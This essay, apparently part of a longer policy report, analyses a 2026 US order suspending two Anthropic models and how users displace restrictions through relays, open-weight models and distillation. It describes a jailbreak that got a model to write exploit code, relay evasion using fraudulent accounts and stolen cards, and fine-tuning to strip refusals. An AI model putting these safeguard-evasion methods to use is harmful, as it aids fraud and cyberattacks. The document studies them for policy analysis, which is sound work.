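On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter formally required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models to them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls this the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

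The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product offered to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

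Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government partly relented. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a second letter exempted these partners' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's own. The government was therefore now restricting Mythos 5 by employer instead of nationality, so even Americans could not use it if their company lacked approval. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

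OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day. Mayer Brown describes a developer, unnamed but evidently OpenAI, that showed the government its next models and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step. No export order required it, so a government can get a developer to restrict access by asking.

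The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

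### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had not used one for an AI model before, though it had used them fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the department's export regulations, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave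 officials a factual basis for that concern. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and the firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

A more basic problem is whether a foreigner who sends a request to a model on an American server and reads the answer has received an export at all. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model fits this definition, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without any transfer of code or technology, was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress when the letter arrived,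 would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

The government's best reply is that access to Claude's answers does transfer some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* counters with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make access to a model a controlled release when it does not do so for object code.

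Under another theory, which *Harvard Law Review* attributes to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, an individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled product. This avoids the question of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter named the models, not particular answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the government's authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear.

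When the controls ended, no court had decided whether access to a model counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. The answer affects what governments can do about displacement. If access is an export, Commerce could order any American provider to screen its users by nationality. If it is not, the department can probably still control the transfer of a model's weights, but it would need new legislation to control the sale of a model's answers, and restrictions on closed models would depend largely on the companies that sell them. A Commerce rule of November 2026 covers chips and rented computing. The department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing limits (BIS, 2026).

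### What the shutdown can show about displacement

From 12 to 26 June no customer had access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so relays had no access to resell. They could still offer Opus 4.8 and other Claude models, but any displacement had to take the form of users replacing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with another model.

The order's wording would have left more room for routing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Anthropic's registration form did not ask for nationality, that users can easily hide their location, and that nothing in the order prevented an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reads the obligations more broadly, warning companies that had built the models into their own software that they might have to stop foreign staff and contractors from using them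 indirectly. The two readings are compatible, because a company can control which employees' requests its software sends to a model but will struggle to control what an authorised employee does with the answer. Anthropic closed both paths by switching the models off for everyone, which also cut off the Americans whom the government had not meant to restrict.

How far users could replace Fable 5 after the shutdown depended on what other models could do. In Anthropic's tests on the tasks in the Amazon report, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the order lifted. If the result is right, though, anyone using Fable 5 for what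 the Amazon researchers did could have switched to another model that evening, and the order would have prevented very little of the conduct that prompted it.

That argument does not apply to everything the two models could do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. An attacker who needed those abilities had no equal substitute in June, so withholding Mythos 5 could still prevent or slow some attacks. The leakage rate for a single order could therefore be close to 1 for simple tasks and much lower for the hardest ones.

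Usage figures for rival and open-weight models from those weeks would be hard to interpret as evidence of replacement. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time to establish how people normally used it. Many customers probably went back to Opus 4.8, and their use would not appear in other companies' figures. The shutdown also left no comparison group, because Americans and foreigners lost Fable 5 on the same evening. Researchers in Vietnam, by contrast, could compare firms that the Convention bound with firms that it did not. Even a clear jump in the use of Kimi would mostly reflect programmers who needed to finish their work, and researchers could learn little about misuse from it.

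### Restricting the supplier instead of the wrongdoer

All of these rules apply to the supplier of a model, whereas the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention applies to the firms that might pay bribes. An access restriction limits whom Anthropic or OpenAI may serve, but someone else would commit fraud or break into computers.

Restricting suppliers is practical because few companies can build a frontier model, and the provider of a closed model can withdraw it from every customer within hours, as Anthropic did. No government could stop its firms from paying bribes that quickly. But the June order applied only to Anthropic, so OpenAI and Moonshot remained free to serve the customers Anthropic had lost, much as Taiwanese and Chinese firms in Vietnam remained free to bribe.

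A barred user has less reason than a bribing firm to hesitate before using an intermediary. A manager who bribes through a Vietnamese distributor still risks prosecution at home, whereas someone who reaches Claude through a relay mainly risks losing the service, and the account Anthropic closes usually belongs to the relay. Laws against fraud and hacking still apply to a person who misuses the model, but they would apply whichever model that person used.

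## Resale of restricted models

A relay, or unofficial reseller, is the nearest AI equivalent of Bio-Rad's Vietnamese distributor, since the customer still gets the original product and a third party takes most of the risk. The comparison doesn't hold for price, because someone who helps a customer get around a rule would normally charge extra, whereas most relays in China charge far less than the provider.

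### The supply chain

In May 2026 Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade as a chain of separate businesses. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them. Their suppliers sell what registration requires, such as foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and agents recruit people to pass identity checks. The relay pools the accounts and replaces those that Anthropic closes. Its customers include individual programmers, companies, and software makers that build Claude into their products.

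Secondary resellers buy access wholesale from a relay and sell it to individuals, often on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. Relays also recruit sales agents, who usually keep 20% to 40% of their sales, according to *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* by the Chinese technology outlet Tech星球. The Vietnamese anti-scam organisation Chongluadao (2026) describes Telegram channels that offer Claude accounts alongside ChatGPT and Gemini packages. In *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, a survey of Taobao in spring 2025, Qian found that many of the sellers had previously topped up game accounts at a discount or helped buyers get round regional restrictions on other products. The most popular Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales, and many of the reviews came from computing students.

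Few people run the whole chain, and starting a relay is cheap. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), an operator named Mo Li puts the cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $300 to $700). Free software handles forwarding, billing and customer accounts. Zhang and colleagues found such software behind 11 of the 17 services they identified.

By spring 2026 four of those 17 services had shut down. The researchers could not tell why, or where the customers went. Bans and competition are both possible causes. Tech星球 reports that some operators earned a million yuan a month early in the boom, partly by teaching other people to run relays. It says a price war then drove small operators out.

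Qian argues that when Anthropic closes one relay, the account merchants and customers remain, so a replacement can open quickly. This is plausible because a relay costs little to start, though nobody has counted how often customers of a closed relay move to another. But every relay depends on Anthropic, a supplier it cannot replace. If Anthropic cut its free credit or made subscriptions harder to share, costs would rise along the whole chain at once.

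Pooling also hides customers from the provider. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source programs that forward requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider. A harmful request and a thousand ordinary ones can therefore reach Anthropic under the same account. If Anthropic closes the account, it temporarily cuts off every customer who shares it without identifying any of them.

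### Why relays undercut the provider

Models process text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge software developers by the token. Qian found that relays typically charge 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that cost $1 from the provider. Discounts generally run from 70% to 90%. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) ranked 49 relays by their median discount, and the ten cheapest were all at least 94% below the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

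Some resellers charged more than the provider, as they would have to if they paid full price and added a fee for evading the ban. In spring 2025, a Claude Pro subscription that cost $20 a month from Anthropic sold on Taobao for 199 yuan ($27), including a VPN to hide the user's location. The extra $7 is a fair guess at the price of getting around the ban. Access through an unofficial copy of the site cost only 65 yuan ($9), so those buyers evaded the restriction for less than half the official price.

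Shared subscriptions can explain a large discount without any theft. Anthropic sells Claude both by the token and for a flat monthly fee, and a heavy user gets much more from a $200 subscription than $200 would buy by the token. Suppose the subscription covers use that would cost $2,000 by the token. A relay that sells all of it at an 80% discount takes in $400, twice what it paid. Operators openly describe doing this. Mo Li told China Newsweek that one account could serve dozens of people in a day, and Tech星球 reports that some relays split each account among 20 people. Relays also resell unused allowances, educational discounts and, in some cases, access that an employee has taken from an employer with a cheap or unlimited supply.

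Free credit costs even less. Providers give it to new accounts to attract customers, and account merchants register accounts in bulk to collect it. Lenhard first saw users do this while working as an engineer at a company that forwards requests to AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviewed Lenhard's investigation, lists other sources of access: companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, stolen credit cards, and card payments that the buyer later reverses.

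The share of the supply that comes from fraud is unknown. Mo Li's rule of thumb is that a relay whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is almost certainly using illicit accounts, and Lenhard's ten cheapest relays all charged less than that. But Mo Li shares accounts for a living and considers it legal, and so has a reason to portray cheaper rivals as criminals. Qian could not determine what proportion of accounts had been opened with stolen cards.

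Relays may also make money from their customers' data. A relay can keep every request and answer, including long exchanges in which Claude writes and corrects working code, which another developer could use for distillation. Several Chinese developers said that cheap access merely attracts customers and that the real profit comes from selling these logs. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that some people sell them to model developers, and China's Ministry of State Security gave a similar warning on 8 June 2026. None of these sources named a buyer, and Qian treats systematic sale as unverified. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online, but their origin is unclear and relays are only one possible source.

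Some discounts are promotions by new relays, which can sell below cost for a while to gain market share without stealing anything. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun opened a relay in May 2026 and promised to subsidise it with at least 100,000 yuan a day, according to Tech星球. Relays can also make up for low prices by supplying a cheaper model under a false name or by overstating how many tokens a customer has used, and researchers have tested for both.

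Nearly all of these savings would still be available if no country were barred. A programmer in Ohio can buy Claude directly but would also pay less through a shared subscription or a stolen card. Some relays look for such customers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found ten English-language relays that undercut the official price, took credit cards or PayPal, and answered requests sent from the United States. Relays also sell models that their Chinese customers could get without help. All three that Zhang and colleagues audited offered DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and one charged five times the official price for it. Customers may find it convenient to use a single account for all models.

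The restrictions still account for some of the demand. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a June 2026 report first published in *WIRED*, explains that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a VPN and a foreign phone number and payment method. Anthropic bans such accounts more aggressively, and users who take the same precautions often lose access to Claude without warning. Relays appeal to startups and professionals because they offer a steadier connection.

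If a relay has 100 customers in a barred country and 40 of them would still use it for its lower price if Anthropic sold there, only the other 60 belong in the numerator of a leakage rate. Nobody has measured the real split, so the size of the relay trade is weak evidence of how much use the restrictions have displaced.

Low prices also change how a restriction works. In the invented bribery market, a firm had to weigh an agent's fee against the risk of punishment, whereas a relay customer saves money by using the intermediary. Discounts were already 70% to 90% in spring 2025, before Anthropic barred Chinese-owned subsidiaries or began identity checks, and they were the same a year later. If those measures raised relays' costs, competition or new sources of cheap accounts kept the increase from reaching customers.

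Cheap relays may even slow the replacement of American models by Chinese ones. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $7.50 per million output tokens through a well-regarded relay, with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which officially costs $4.20. It argues that Chinese developers have to keep their prices low because they compete with discounted American models. If so, a crackdown on relays would send some customers to Chinese models, much as non-member firms could enter the invented market once member-country firms had no agent to hire.

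### What relay customers receive

Relay customers may be getting around a restriction or unknowingly buying a replacement, depending on which model the relay supplies. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the first systematic audit of which models relays provide. They began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code called a language model over the internet. Of these, 21 used a relay. The researchers then searched other code for the same relay addresses and found the 17 services and 187 papers.

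They then tested three of the services between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek, which gave 24 combinations of service and model. They did not test Claude. They used a fingerprinting program to send each combination a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed, giving answers that looked more like those of a different model. In a trial on services they had set up themselves, the program was right 96% of the time.

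The failure rate of nearly half overstates how often customers received a cheap substitute for an American model. Four of the 11 failures involved DeepSeek. In another four, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. In the other three, out of 18 combinations sold as OpenAI or Google models, the answers resembled those of a small open-weight model.

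Two of those three are doubtful. The program matched relays' "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet these relays scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small should have done far worse. The relays may have switched models between tests, or the program may have been wrong. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that hidden instructions and altered settings can change a model's answers enough to make a relay look dishonest even when it serves the model it advertises. On this evidence, most customers who paid for an American model probably got one, so most of these sales were probably routing.

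The relays did not always deliver a model in full working order. Zhang and colleagues audited three relays, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the American medical licensing examination. The model scored 83.82% when they bought access directly and about 37% through each relay. Its fingerprint matched at all three relays, but Qian cites the result as evidence of model swapping and wrongly says that the researchers audited 17. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays had reduced the reasoning the model does before it answers, which saves money. The three relay scores were so close that they probably had a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or something in how the relays handled the test.

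The audit also tested whether relays weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers sent harmful requests using four known techniques for getting past refusals, and another model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Relays scored higher than official access in some cases and lower in others. With one technique, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one relay and 0.02 officially, both close to harmless. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more harmful answers officially (0.90) than through the relays (about 0.67), though the lower scores may only mean that the relays' version gave poorer answers in general.

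Most of the prices in this audit ranged from 30% below the official rate to 9% above it, so it provides little evidence about relays that charge a tenth of the official rate. One of the three services drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of them as degraded or of undisclosed origin. The researchers chose the supply marked as official, so customers who pick the cheapest option may fare worse.

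Wu and colleagues tested newer models and more cheap relays. In October 2026 they bought GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays, ten that charged less than the provider and ten that charged the same or more. For each model, they prepared 25 questions that the real model could answer but cheaper models mostly could not, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably from the provider's, compared with two of the other ten. A split this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if price made no difference. At the worst relay, the model sold as Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for Opus 5 bought from Anthropic.

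A low score does not show which model a relay is using, because the relay's hidden instructions can also make answers worse, but the errors can give clues. The model that one relay offered as GPT-6 Astra sometimes named the winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes answered that nobody had won it yet, which suggests that some requests were reaching an older model. A relay can also score well while substituting another model for some requests. When the researchers simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

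Quality also changed from week to week. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, nine differed from the official model both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Better tests may help. *KBF* (2026), which introduced the method that Wu and colleagues adapted, reports catching all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money, with no false alarms in 16 controls. But a customer would have to keep running such tests and would need official access for comparison, which barred customers lack.

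Relays can also overcharge. Five of the 20 reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider counted for identical requests. On one question that OpenAI measured at 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. One of the three let customers see their balance, and it charged for the extra tokens. It billed most of them at a tenth of the usual rate, as text the system had already processed, but by its own price list the input still cost about 17 times as much as 36 tokens would have. The extra tokens would more than cancel a 90% discount on a short question but would hardly matter on a long one.

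Wu and colleagues found no malicious content in 3,332 answers. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral researcher in California, told China Newsweek that a test of more than 400 relays had found nine that inserted malicious code. The two results are compatible, since at that rate a sample of 20 relays would probably include none that inserted malicious code.

These defects make relays less attractive than their low prices suggest. A student may accept an unreliable Claude at a tenth of the price, but a company with confidential code may not. The restrictions could therefore deter cautious customers more than careless ones, even though relays charge both the same.

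### Where the intermediary is

A Vietnamese subcontractor works in the country where the bribe is paid, whereas a relay is spread over several countries.

| Part of the trade | Where reports place it | Under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Beijing and Shanghai; some operators live overseas | May not resell from anywhere |
| Server | Outside mainland China | Usually in a permitted country |
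| Account holder | Varies; agents recruit in Africa and Latin America | Must appear to be in a permitted country |
| User | Mostly mainland China, but some relays also serve Americans | Barred in China, permitted in the United States |

A student in Chengdu might pay an operator in Beijing, whose server in Tokyo sends the request to Anthropic through an account that someone in Peru verified. The student and the operator both live in China, which is barred from access, but the server and the account are in places where Anthropic sells. The *WIRED* report describes relays as businesses that buy access outside China and redistribute it inside. This looks more like smuggling than like a bribe paid through a foreign subcontractor. The operators with offices in Haidian bring the restricted product to their customers, who do not have to find an intermediary abroad.

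"A reseller in a non-member country" therefore describes only part of the trade. It fits the Beijing operator, since China does not enforce Anthropic's rules or American ones. But China can restrain relays for its own reasons, even without any interest in keeping Claude out of the country. Qian notes that Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, though small relays mostly ignore these requirements without consequence. The Ministry of State Security has warned that relays leak users' data, and Shanghai police detained one operator over illegally obtained access.

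A count of servers would not show where the trade is based. *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. Even a reliable count by country would show only where requests enter the provider's network. An operator can move a server to another country without moving its office or losing customers.

Singapore's high use of Claude is the best-known possible sign that people route access through a third country. Qian reports that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and hints that users in China are the reason. Two examples give this some support. Qian was able to use Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore, without facing an identity check. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* repeats an account from people familiar with the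 matter that Ant Group gave its employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network linked to its Singapore entity. Neither route involves a relay. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, also attributes Claude's quiet success in China to businesses, including large technology firms, that get round the restrictions.

But Singapore would probably rank high anyway. It is rich and English-speaking, and many international technology and finance companies have their regional offices there. It also has only about six million people, so a little outside traffic could raise its ranking a lot. Suppose 10% of residents, or 600,000 people, use Claude. Another 300,000 users connecting from China would raise the apparent rate to 15%, but they would be only about 0.02% of China's population. Even if Singapore's ranking were almost entirely the result of routing, it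 would be very weak evidence of how common routing is in China.

Hours of use and language would not distinguish Chinese users of Claude from Singaporean ones either, because Singapore is in the same time zone as Beijing and many Singaporeans write in Chinese. A change over time would be more informative. If subsidiaries of Chinese companies had accounted for much of Singapore's use, that use should have fallen relative to similar cities after Anthropic barred them in September 2025. Singapore still led the ranking seven months later, which could mean that those companies had found another way to get access or that they had never accounted for much of the use.

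## Open-weight models hosted, fine-tuned and trained abroad

Anthropic can cut off a relay, but it cannot stop a customer from replacing Claude with an open-weight model. How far this undoes a restriction depends mostly on how good those models are and whether their developers can keep improving them.

### Running a downloaded model

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Once someone downloads the weights, Moonshot cannot control who uses that copy or see what they ask it.

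Running the copy takes far more memory than a home computer has. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of eight Nvidia B300 chips. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to a market index quoted alongside *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), so eight would cost about $58 an hour. A small company or a fraud ring could afford that, but an individual would more likely pay a hosting company, which spreads the cost over many customers.

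Someone who rents chips and installs the model themselves also avoids any checks that a host might make, because the owner of the chips usually sees only that a customer is paying and the chips are in use.

Chinese open-weight models can also be hosted in the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers that build products on them. An American company that sells access to K3 breaks none of Anthropic's rules, because it isn't selling Claude. If Anthropic closes the account of a swindler in Ohio, he can switch to a Chinese model on a server in Virginia. Researchers could detect replacement in Vietnam by sorting firms by home country, but that wouldn't work here, because the user and the host are both in a member country and only the weights come from outside.

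Axios reports that K3 costs 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, but relays usually discount Claude by more than that, so their customers have little financial reason to switch. People have better reasons to use an open-weight model if they want a steady connection, don't want a relay to read their code, or make requests that Claude would refuse.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. An open-weight model is six months behind if it scores as well as the best closed model did six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap with an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* gives a separate result for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate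 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports one by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
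| CAISI, April 2026, via Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026, via Semafor | Cyber | The best available | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month gap equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's figure for the general gap is twice as large, perhaps because it describes a single model on a different set of tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI had put the cyber gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025, so that gap has narrowed. The general gap, however, widened slightly after October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

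The strongest open-weight models come from China, one of the countries that OpenAI and Anthropic bar from using their models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.AI (Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though it trailed the best American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, led Epoch AI's cyber ranking in October.

Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities an open-weight model has and which it lacks. In tests by the evaluation company Arena, for example, Moonshot's K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), so someone who needs a web page built loses very little by switching to it. Across the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 outscored Fable 5 on 12 and Opus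 4.8 on 30.

For hacking, however, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further from finishing than 17 out of 32 suggests.

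The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be widest in long attacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that the gap was larger on this simulation than on short, narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro. Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones.

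Even so, K3 completed the simulated attack. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's lag behind the best models therefore doesn't protect such companies. The Decoder quotes AISI as calling the risk from open models' growing cyber skills "persistent and irreversible".

A restriction on a closed model therefore buys time. Suppose that a new closed model makes a certain kind of attack possible, and that a restriction prevents 100 such attacks a month. Six months later an equally capable open-weight model appears and every would-be attacker switches to it. After a year, the restriction has prevented 1,200 attacks with the closed model, but 600 have happened with the open-weight one, so the leakage rate is 0.5. After two years it is 0.75. For any period longer than the gap,

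leakage rate = 1 − (gap ÷ period)

A gap of four months gives a first-year rate of 0.67, and a gap of eight months gives 0.33. These rates are too pessimistic if defenders use the time well, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners could with Mythos, because attackers can't exploit a flaw in month seven if its owner fixed it in month five. They are too optimistic if attackers can do what they need with a weaker model from the first day, as some apparently could with the tasks that prompted the June order.

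### Fine-tuning and refusals

The provider of a closed model decides how customers may fine-tune it and can inspect the result. With open weights, anyone with the computing power can fine-tune the model to weaken its refusals without the developer knowing.

Fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who further trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 10,750 examples. Their project was unrelated to removing refusals, but it indicates how much data fine-tuning can take. A university group or a modest business could assemble that many examples.

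A test of how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests measures the copy its developer released. Refusals in that copy still stop casual users and customers of a host that serves the model unchanged, but they give much less protection against someone prepared to alter the model or pay for an altered one. The refusal rate is more informative for a closed model because every customer gets the version with its safeguards in place, including relay customers whose requests actually reach the provider.

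A business that sells altered models is an intermediary, as Bio-Rad's distributor was. The distributor had to pay the hospital officials again for each round of sales, so stopping the distributor would have stopped the payments. But a fine-tuner alters a model only once. Customers can then copy the file and pass it on, and those copies keep working even if the business is closed.

The fine-tuner's country matters less for the same reason. An altered model works equally well wherever its maker lives, and the maker, the server and the user may be in three different countries. A tally of altered models on a public site might include downloads, but it wouldn't show where people run the models or what for. Some people alter models for good reasons, such as testing a company's defences with a model that doesn't refuse to write an attack.

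Location matters more for the largest models. Few people can run K3 at home, let alone retrain it, so most customers for an altered K3 would need a company to run it for them. That company needs servers and a way to take payment, and the authorities can intervene at either point. A small model that runs on a single computer gives them far less to find, though it is also less useful to an attacker.

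Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new skills. Someone who wants to misuse AI may therefore have to choose between a stronger closed model that refuses and a weaker open-weight model that doesn't. For this person, the effective gap between the two may be smaller than the number of months in the table, which reflects the models' capabilities but not what a provider's filters block. K3 with its refusals removed might be more useful in an attack than Fable 5 with its safeguards on, even though Fable 5 is the better model.

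Ordinary users, by contrast, have more reason to use Claude through a relay, since it rarely refuses to fix their code. Access restrictions could therefore send ordinary users mainly to relays and people with harmful aims mainly to open-weight models. If so, we could infer little about where misuse goes from the thriving relay trade.

### Distillation: how relays can improve the substitutes

Developers can use relays for distillation, training their own model on a restricted model's answers, which can later give them a better substitute for the restricted model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to Chinese developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers, for example, took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built their training examples from the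 results, after which they no longer needed o1.

Developers commonly use distillation, often on their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distill their models' answers, a use their terms restrict. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through a total of more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

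| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers; politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and the use of software tools; later, Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools |

These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill. It traced them to the companies through internet addresses and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax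 moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian argues that most of the trade serves ordinary users, and that Anthropic and the US government are wrong to see these networks as tools that a few laboratories designed for distillation. Anthropic's own account fits this view quite well, since it describes commercial services with other customers. On that reading, students and programmers keep the relays in business, and their traffic hides the laboratories' requests.

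The US government took up the accusation on 23 April in a memo to federal agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of relay accounts to copy American models' abilities. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. But he added that distillation lets their makers strip out security protocols, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies and consider ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memo imposed no penalties, and Lawfare doubted that it would frighten China's laboratories.

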